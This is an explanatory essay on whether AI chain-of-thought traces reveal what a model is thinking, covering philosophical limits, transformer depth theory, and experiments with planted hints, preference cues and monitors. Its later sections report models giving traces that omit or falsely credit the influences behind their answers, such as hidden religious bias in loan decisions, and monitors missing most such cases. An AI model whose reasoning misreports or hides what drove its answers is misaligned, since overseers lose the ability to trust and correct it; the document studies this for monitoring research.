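# Chain of thought as evidence of what an AI system is thinking: what it leaves out and which systems it describes

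## Chain of thought and the two limits on what it shows

A chain of thought is text that an AI language model generates before its answer and then uses as input for what follows. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might first write that the third side is the square root of 169, which is 13 cm, and then add the three sides to get 30 cm. A trace is the chain written for one question. Traces read like a person working through a problem, and many researchers treat them as a record of what the system was thinking. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

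Most of the argument about using chain of thought as evidence of what an AI system is thinking concerns whether the reasons in a trace are the ones that produced the answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) named two further limits, either of which can hold even when every sentence in the trace is true. A trace leaves out attitudes and internal steps that played a part, and it is evidence only about systems that reason by writing.

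### How a model writes, and what the written steps add

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers arranged in layers. Training fixes these numbers, which are called weights. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn transforms these lists, using information from earlier tokens, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network uses the last layer's output at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and in a standard language model it produces one token. The software adds that token to the input and begins the next pass.

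A model that starts on its answer at once gives a direct answer. The essay *What is neuralese?* (2026) calls the output of a single pass a "snap answer", which is often good when the question only calls for knowledge. Problems with many dependent steps are harder because the number of layers limits serial depth, the number of computing steps that can happen one after another within a pass.

Writing out its steps gives the model more room to work. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives the example of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model first writes down 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the input of every later pass, so the text works as scratch paper. A trace is therefore part of the computation, unlike an explanation composed afterwards. But a separate forward pass produces each token,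 and a reader sees only the token and not the rest of that pass.

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022 two groups, led by Jason Wei and Takeshi Kojima, found that models solved more reasoning problems when the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. From 2024 developers trained models to write a chain of thought without being prompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained to use its chain of thought productively through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so it favours text that helps the model reach that answer, whether or not the text describes the underlying computation. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users only a small part of its models' chains of thought.

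These models have become very capable, but it is still unclear how to read their traces. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus mentions a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The article still describes the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled".

### Propositional attitudes and the thought log

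A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as *it will rain today*. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, fearing it, or thinking it 25% likely, which philosophers call a credence of 0.25. People explain one another's behaviour mostly in these terms, and Chalmers expects that they will need to explain AI systems the same way. Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that aims to kill people and in one that aims to spare them. Knowing only the proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

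People disagree about whether a neural network can believe or want anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a looser notion, the generalized propositional attitude, which does not require a mind. Even a thermostat has such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. To work out what an internal state represents, he looks at its causes and effects. For example, a pattern of activity plausibly represents cats if it appears when there are cats in the picture and makes the system talk about cats when someone amplifies it.

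Some readers, including the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, doubt that propositions are the natural unit here. In *eggsyntax's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, eggsyntax observes that a lot of human thinking consists of sensation, imagery and inner dialogue, but grants that propositional attitudes would be a more useful language for interpreting a model than long lists of activations.

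Thought logging is Chalmers's name for recording a system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. The logger would take the computational facts about a system as its input and produce a list of attitudes. His sample log, from a game of chess, has four entries, which come to this:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: queen to f8 wins.
- Goal: play queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

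An opponent who sees only the move cannot tell whether the player thought it likely to win or tried it in desperation, but a reader of the log can.

No log could list everything a system believes, however. A system that believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and since any clause could follow the *or*, the list of such beliefs is endless. These beliefs are dispositional, meaning that the system has them even when it isn't using them. In a network, the weights would encode them. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time and would show up in the activations. Chalmers suggests that a log could include only the occurrent attitudes, the most significant ones on some scale, or those that match a query.

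Lucius Bushnaq, replying in eggsyntax's thread, thinks the endless list reveals a flaw in the definition. A network that has stored *p or q* and can look it up works differently from one that has stored only *p* and derives *p or q* when asked, but the log would describe both the same way. Without much enthusiasm, he suggests listing only the attitudes that the system can activate with less than a certain amount of computation, and setting the cutoff "as applications demand".

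Each of these cutoffs has to be justified by what the log is for, and the same is true of a trace. Any finite text omits some attitudes, so an omission counts against a trace only if it matters for that purpose. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer a workable standard: a trace has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They add that a trace can meet this standard without mentioning a cue in the prompt that swayed the answer. Someone auditing a model for bias would need a stricter test.

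### False traces and incomplete traces

Chalmers writes that, in the best case, chains of thought, or traces, could serve as a sort of thought logging. He calls them "pre-interpreted" because they arrive as sentences that express propositions, some of which give goals and probabilities outright. By contrast, a researcher who studies activations with probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a chosen fact from activations, typically has to train one for each proposition. Traces also sound plausible. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, likens them to what a tutor might tell a student. And when people think out loud, what they say often gives some insight into how they reason.

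He ranks unfaithfulness as the first limitation. An unfaithful trace gives a false account of how the model reached its answer, and he cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave false reasons for their answers. Incompleteness is a separate fault, in which a trace leaves out attitudes or steps that mattered, even if everything in it is true.

Suppose a user with a meeting at 11:00 asks a model which train to catch: the 9:10, which arrives at 10:25, or the 9:40, which arrives at 10:55. The model recommends the 9:10. Suppose also that we can see why from a perfect log of its internal states: the model compared the arrival times, estimated a one-in-three chance that the later train would be delayed, and ranked missing the meeting as far worse than waiting half an hour. If the chain of thought gives the cheaper fare as the reason, it is unfaithful, because fares played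 no part. If it instead lists the two arrival times and then recommends the 9:10, every line is true and the model did use the times, but the chain of thought omits the estimate of delay and the ranking that decided the recommendation. Someone who checked it against the timetable would find no mistake. The omission doesn't matter to a traveller who only wanted the arrival times, but a rail company would need the missing information to predict how the model will advise its other passengers.

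The example works only because the perfect log gives the reader independent evidence of the internal state to check a report against. Researchers have no such log, so they need substitutes, such as planting a hint in the prompt and looking for it in the trace. Chalmers considers traces "likely to be highly incomplete" but offers no experiment on this point.

Barez and colleagues divide the faults differently. They call a trace *faithful* only if it meets three criteria. It must be procedurally sound, which means that its steps follow the standards of correct reasoning, whether those come from logic, probability or law. Its statements must be causally relevant, and a statement fails this test if someone can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. The trace must also be complete, disclosing all the relevant causes of the conclusion. To show how a trace can fail, they return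 to the triangle and add a false hint to the prompt, that the three sides sum to 32 cm. A model may copy that total into its last step without mentioning the hint. The trace still looks like a calculation from the lengths of the sides, even though the total came from the hint.

Under this scheme an incomplete trace counts as unfaithful, whereas Chalmers lists incompleteness and unfaithfulness as separate faults. Zaman and Srivastava also separate the two. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, spreads its computation over many parallel operations, so a step-by-step account always leaves something out. They argue that calling this loss unfaithfulness confuses a summary with a falsehood. The two positions are closer than their terms suggest, since Barez and colleagues also accept a trace that doesn't match the internal computation one-to-one, as long as it gives sufficient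 insight into the model's reasoning for a particular task.

Someone who wants to know what a system was thinking needs its chain of thought to be causally relevant and complete, but not necessarily sound. A model that reasons badly and writes down its reasoning exactly would fail the soundness criterion, even though the trace would be a perfect record of that reasoning.

### Which systems a trace describes

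Chalmers calls his other limit restricted generality, meaning that a chain of thought is evidence only about systems that use it to reason. Someone can generate a chain for any other system, but it plays no role in that system, and he sees even less reason to expect it to reflect what goes on inside.

LessWrong users disagreed about which systems Chalmers had in mind. eggsyntax found the passage confused and wondered whether he had missed that ordinary language models can write chains of thought. cubefox replied that the passage concerns systems that do not use one, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, diffusion models (which typically produce images by removing noise in stages) and a language model that answers immediately. If asked afterwards how it got its answer, such a language model will produce something that looks like a chain of thought. That text did not exist when the model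 answered, so it could be "pure confabulation".

This did not fully persuade eggsyntax, who said that a chain of thought for AlphaGo seemed nonsensical because AlphaGo has no language. To eggsyntax, Chalmers's phrase "unmoored from the original system" also suggested taking a chain of thought from one model and applying it to another. cubefox answered that people want a verbal explanation of any system's decisions, including AlphaGo's move 37, and eggsyntax agreed that such an explanation would be useful.

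cubefox's reading fits the text better. Chalmers's test is whether the chain plays a role in the system, and a later explanation of a direct answer fails it just as a commentary on AlphaGo does. Still, the word *system* invites the objection, because the same model may reason in writing about one question and answer the next one directly. It makes more sense to ask how a system reasoned on a given occasion, and the answer can take three forms besides ordinary written reasoning.

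A language model that answers directly, without a chain of thought, can still describe itself when asked, with the same weights and in a language it already uses. But the description comes from new forward passes, whose input includes the finished answer.

A model may also do more of its reasoning in activations while still writing a trace. Looped models, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token, are the current example. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra uses this method and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited how far the model relies on it. Raschka, who thinks Astra probably has some looping, points out that the model still writes traces and that looping adds computation before each token. In such a model, restricted generality is a matter of degree and overlaps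 with incompleteness, because the trace is still evidence about the system but covers a smaller share of its reasoning.

A system without language, such as AlphaGo or an image generator, cannot write anything about itself. Any account in words has to come from another model or from an added language component.

Chalmers considers one way around the limit, which is to train a system that does not reason in text to report its internal states accurately as it works. He thinks this is the thought-logging problem again, and that chains of thought would have no special part in solving it. He does not explain why, but presumably the difficulty is that the training needs a measure of which reports are accurate. That measure requires ground truth about the system's attitudes, which a working thought log would be needed to provide. Researchers have since tested the claim by training models to report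 internal states that the researchers could measure in other ways.

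## Theory: how much computation can stay unwritten

How much a trace leaves out depends on how much a model can compute without writing it down. Two limits follow from the transformer's design. A token carries far less information than the activations that produced it, and the network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it must output a token.

### How much a token can hold

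A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, such answers, so a token carries at most about 17 bits. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token. If the list has 10,000 numbers and the computer uses 16 bits for each, it has room for 160,000 bits, as much as about 9,600 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives figures of about 15 bits per token and 40,960 bits per vector for a smaller network. The forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares a token to a single number in the vector, which holds about as much. Another post, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, points out that a model loses information both when it computes the probabilities for the next token and when it picks one.

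Most tokens carry much less than 17 bits. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when the model could easily have picked a different token and close to zero when it was almost bound to pick this one. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sampled a million tokens from chains of thought and found that 80% had entropy below one bit. The predictable ones were often word endings, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that the most predictable 60% of tokens added almost nothing to the total entropy. But entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not the reader's. A model that has just written "the square root of 169 is" will almost certainly write 13 next, so that token has almost no entropy, even though it tells the answer to a reader who didn't know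 it.

The 160,000 bits are an upper limit too. Small errors and noise make part of the storage useless, so *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) counts only the bits per number that the network can reliably recover. If that were two bits instead of 16, the vector would hold 20,000. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted an input vector separately for each text until a language model could recover the text from it. This worked for up to 1,568 tokens, about 100 times more than existing compression methods achieve. But Kuratov and colleagues packed those vectors deliberately, and nothing suggests that a model answering a question fills its activations in the same way.

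The capacity argument therefore bounds what a model could compute and leave out, but it doesn't measure what the model does leave out. Much of a vector may repeat the prompt, keep track of grammar or contain nothing useful. In a standard model, the weights and the text so far determine every activation, so anyone who has both can in principle recompute the whole vector, but they would still lack a way to tell what the numbers represent.

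### How many steps fit between tokens

While a model reads and writes, the software stores some of the activations from each layer so that later tokens can use them. From earlier tokens, each layer can read only what lower layers computed, so the stored activations don't give the model an unlimited private workspace. When layer 40 works on a new token, for example, it can't read anything that layer 40 or any higher layer computed for earlier tokens. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored activations "depth-frozen".

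Information that passes from one token to the next in this way moves up at least one layer each time. In a model with 100 layers, it reaches the top after at most 100 steps, and it can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which is fed into the next pass. So even if the model has read a whole book, no chain of computation can run through more than 100 layers without going through a token the model has written.

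Suppose a model with 100 layers has to square a number, divide the result by a fixed number, keep the remainder, and then do the same to that remainder, 500 times in all. Assume that:

- each layer can do exactly one of these steps;
- there is no shortcut, so step 2 has to wait for step 1 and so on;
- one token can hold a complete intermediate result;
- reading and writing tokens uses up no layers.

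The first pass does steps 1 to 100 and writes down the result. The second pass reads it, does steps 101 to 200 and writes down that result. The fifth pass finishes step 500 and writes the answer. The model needs a minimum of four intermediate tokens, and the other 495 results can stay in the activations. If each step took two layers, the model would need ten passes and nine intermediate tokens.

The assumption that there is no shortcut matters most. Imagine a list of 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing the number of an earlier box. The task is to start from the last box and follow the numbers for 500 moves. A person would open 500 boxes one after another. A transformer could instead work out, for every box at once, where two moves lead, then use those results to work out where four moves lead, then eight. Nine rounds of doubling would cover 512 moves. The task looks as long as the squaring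 task but would easily fit into one pass. So the number of steps a person takes is a poor guide to the number a network needs.

### What theorists have proved

Complexity theorists study what transformers can compute as the input gets longer while the number of layers stays the same. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class NC¹, which includes TC⁰, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, and many of the results below depend on this conjecture.

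Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. For an input of length n, they found:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None (known from earlier work) | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
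| Proportional to n | Among other things, simulating any finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem for which so few chain-of-thought tokens would help. Their proofs assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. Their proofs of what transformers can do also simplify attention, the mechanism that reads earlier tokens, and slightly change how each layer rescales its inputs.

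Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, kept the precision fixed, which is closer to real hardware. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With T intermediate tokens, it can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate at each step, since each new token gets a fresh pass through all the layers. They also proved that, for an input of length n, about log n tokens do not expand what the transformer can compute in this setting, because a trace that short has so few possible values that a circuit of fixed depth can try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent.

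To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks, including one much like the squaring example. Another task was to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the five positions at random, while models that wrote out the partial results solved the task. A third group was trained on the same partial results but could not write them down before answering. These models did worse on the hard serial tasks than the models that could, so the advantage came from writing and not just from the extra training data.

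Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer these problems directly only if its size grows faster than any power of the input length. But a transformer of fixed size can solve them if it writes out the working, using five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. In their construction the working is in ordinary mathematical notation, so people can understand the steps that the network relies on.

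Later work has mostly extended these results. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that even transformers with low precision and the standard attention mechanism can imitate a general-purpose computer by writing tokens.

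These theorems don't settle what any particular model can do. They concern inputs that grow without limit, but a real model has a maximum input length, and its fixed number of layers may be more than enough for the problems people give it. A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Measuring the depth of real models

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate opaque serial depth by breaking a network down into operations on at most two numbers, such as addition or multiplication. The depth is the length of the longest path through these operations that does not pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth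 of three, because four additions can happen in parallel, then two, then one.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally too hard, so researchers calculate an upper bound on its depth from a circuit known to work. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). Their automatic calculator gives results about 28% higher than their calculations by hand, but takes seconds instead of hours.

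Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 100-layer model in the squaring example has vectors of 10,000 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens. The formula gives 100 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 9,000. Doubling the length of the text adds 100 to this, doubling the size of the vectors adds 400, and doubling the number of layers adds 9,000. The formula counts 90 steps per layer, where the example counted one, because it counts single operations on numbers. One inference may take many such operations, so a depth of 9,000 doesn't mean the model can make 9,000 inferences in a row.

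The result also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the person doing the calculation. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule: text counts if the model learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and developers haven't added symbols without a human meaning or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. By this standard, no open-source model that uses a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over the years. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as earlier models, and looping would be one way to achieve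 that.

Depth is a property of the architecture, so it gives only limited information about traces. If a developer trains a model to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, the trace leaves out more but the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues also count a chain of thought as readable even if further training has turned it into gibberish, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training starts. Some depth is also of little use for reasoning. They consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in their definition, since it comes from long sequences of operations that do very little computing.

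### The argument from necessity

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces can be good evidence because of the depth limit. If a task needs more serial steps than one pass allows, and the model has no other way to send information back to its lower layers, it must write some of its intermediate results into the text to work through the task. They distinguish this from cases in which a model could do without a chain of thought but tends to write one anyway. A change in training can remove that tendency but not the depth limit, which comes from the architecture.

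Some experimental evidence supports this. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that they could do well only with a chain of thought, and the models struggled to hide what a monitor was looking for. A later paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), calls the opportunity to monitor chains of thought "fragile", because new training rewards or architectures could remove the need for readable text.

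The argument is valid, but it is hard to know when it applies, because for most questions nobody knows the minimum number of serial steps needed. The model may remember the answer from training, or it may have a shortcut like the one for the boxes. The argument is most likely to apply to searches of unknown length. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot keep trying options until one works. Models have also become better at answering without writing out their reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring chains of thought.

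Even when the argument applies, it guarantees very little text. In the squaring example, the model had to write only four of the 499 intermediate results. Real traces are often much longer than the depth limit requires, but most of the text in them is there because training led the model to write that way, and a reader can't use the depth limit to judge whether that part is complete.

### Text as stored state

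The argument from necessity shows that the model uses information in the text, but not that the words have their ordinary meaning for the model. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. The solver should write whatever will be useful after the next memory loss, possibly in a private shorthand. They argue that the tokens of a chain of thought are likewise stored state, which the next pass needs in order to continue, rather than a description of what earlier passes did. Unlike a thought log, which would record past attitudes even if they no longer matter, stored state can omit anything that the next pass doesn't need or can easily work out again.

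They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. One program could write down the first five numbers and use them all to calculate the sixth, but the list would not show the formula. Another could calculate two numbers at a time, write down only the second, and recalculate the missing ones whenever it needed them. A third could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 from each number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers literally would get every one wrong.

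*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) modified a transformer so that a single token with no meaning in any language could store a whole intermediate number. The model kept most of its ability to solve multiplication and other multi-step problems, which supports the idea that chain of thought helps by storing intermediate values.

This shows that a private code is possible, but not that ordinary models use one. Korbak and colleagues expect that people can understand a chain of thought by default, because models learn to write by imitating human text and so tend to use words as people do. This expectation is based on the effects of training and doesn't follow from the depth limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the case for it weakens as developers train models more heavily for correct answers.

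Readers also can't always tell from ordinary words how much a step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces off after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both suggested checking for a possible mistake. One made no difference, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of its original answer from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges that read the traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and most of the analysis used mathematics problems. Nothing in the result suggests that the models used a code, and the words may well have had their normal meanings.

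### Attitudes that need few steps

The depth limit forces a model to write out steps only when a computation is too long for a single pass, and many of the attitudes in a thought log would take few steps to form. The model that recommended the 9:10 train estimated the risk of a delay and ranked a missed meeting as worse than a wait. Neither judgement obviously takes more steps than a single pass allows. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that relevant reasoning may stay out of the text even on hard tasks, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning.

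Such an attitude can also last without being written. Suppose someone asks a model for the usual dose of a painkiller, and the wording makes the model suspect that the patient is a child. This suspicion might take 30 layers to form while the model reads the question. The software stores the result, and the layers above the 30th can read it in every later pass, so the suspicion could influence every word of the trace and the answer. If training has built a goal into the weights, the model may not even need to form and store it, because it is available in every pass from the start.

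If the model's suspicion instead led it to work through a long plan with many dependent steps, some of the intermediate results would have to appear in the text. But those results could come from steps that make sense for any patient, such as converting a weight from pounds to kilograms, and the trace would not have to mention a child.

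## Experiments with planted influences: what traces fail to mention

The suspicion that a patient is a child was an invented example. In a real model, nobody would know such a suspicion existed, so nobody could notice that the trace left it out. Researchers get around this by planting an influence themselves. They add a cue to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and read the trace to see whether it mentions the cue.

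### How the experiment works

Suppose researchers give a model 400 multiple-choice questions and record its answers. They then repeat the questions, adding a line to each that says a professor favours a particular wrong option. On 100 questions the model switches to the professor's option, and 60 of those 100 traces mention the professor, a raw mention rate of 60%.

Some of the switches would have happened without the cue, because the software picks tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. To estimate how many, the researchers ask all 400 questions again without the cue. Suppose the model switches to the professor's option on 20 of them. The cue then accounts for about 80 of the 100 switches, and in the other 20 there was no influence to mention. If all 60 mentions belong to the 80 real cases, the corrected rate is 60/80, or 75%. The correction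 applies only to the total, because nobody can tell which 20 switches were accidental. A single trace that doesn't mention the professor therefore doesn't prove an omission.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the traces did not mention them.

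The models in that study predated those trained to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six types of cue. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, when a cue had changed the answer, Claude's traces mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the rates modestly, then the gains levelled off.

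### Newer results and the problem of counting mentions

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no relation to model size. Young did not correct for chance, but had the models pick the most probable token at each step, which removes most of the randomness.

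The results depended heavily on the type of cue and the method of counting. Young's main figures come from one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the answer in the trace depended on the cue. A second method first searched the trace for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to three other AI judges.

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
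|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth cue, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

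The professor's row shows how much the result depends on the definition of acknowledgement. Nearly every trace contained words about the professor, but the judge found that only about half of them relied on the professor's opinion. The same problem makes it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the cues in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit wording of the cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Cornish and Rogers's *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found an even wider range within a single study of 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

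The overall rate can also be far lower than Young's. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses 1,016 traces from the BonaFide collection, in which every answer follows a misleading hint. BonaFide labels 87.5% of these traces unfaithful. Some are incomplete because they don't mention the hint, and others falsely credit the answer to a made-up source.

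Traces still mention the hint more often than final answers do, so someone who sees only the answer misses much of what the model wrote about it. In a rough word count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, finds that trace and answer diverged in 55.4% of the cases where the model gave the answer the hint pointed to.

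A trace can also mention a cue without recording what the model decided to do about it. In a thought log, the belief that the user is a conservative and the goal of suiting the answer to a conservative would be separate entries. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, looked for the entry recording the goal. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails. The information either summarized the preference directly or left the model to infer it from raw material. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models recorded the decision to do so less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference.

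The raw material is harder to read, but that doesn't fully explain the second difference. When Gema and colleagues compared summaries and raw material that models had rated as equally clear, the summaries still had an advantage of 13 to 14 percentage points. The exact levels are less certain, because a second AI judge found more recorded decisions for every model.

### Passing remarks and ordinary details

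A model may comment on a line that gives away the answer because it is odd to find one in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) used casual remarks instead. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. A second AI model, the monitor, was told which remark to look for. It then read the trace and judged whether the remark had influenced the first model's answer.

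Across seven reasoning models, such remarks reversed 31% to 53% of everyday choices, and the monitor detected the influence in only 16% of the reversals. When the cue was a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers, the monitor caught 5% of the changed answers for six of the models, but 75% for Grok 3 Mini. On programming tasks, the monitor caught 93% of the cases in which a remark led the model to choose a different software library. For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only a summary of the trace, so some of the omissions may come from the summariser rather than the model.

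The researchers still chose these remarks in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences nobody had thought to test. An AI model reads a small sample of job, loan or university applications and suggests details that might matter. For each detail, the software produces two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without, and compares the decisions. If the differences were random, decisions would flip in each direction about equally often, so a clear imbalance is evidence of an influence. The last step is to check how often the traces cite the detail as a reason.

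Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It didn't give religion as a reason in either trace. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while in the approval it treated the same debts as outweighed by good credit. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. An effect this small leaves most decisions unchanged, and someone reading a single trace would have no reason to suspect it.

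### OpenAI's test suite

Hint experiments cover only one way in which a trace can be informative. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a broader suite for their paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes its 13 evaluations, which are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests add a cue and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace that it changed the model's behaviour.
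- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list beforehand. The monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a measurable feature of the result, such as cheating on a programming task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it from the trace.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases in which it correctly reports no influence. In the example with the professor, the corrected detection rate was 75%. Suppose the monitor also wrongly reports an influence in four of 100 traces written without the cue. The score is then 0.75 × 0.96, or 0.72. A monitor that reported an influence every time would detect all the real cases but score 1 × 0, or 0. The suite corrects for chance separately for each question, using 30 runs with the cue and 30 without.

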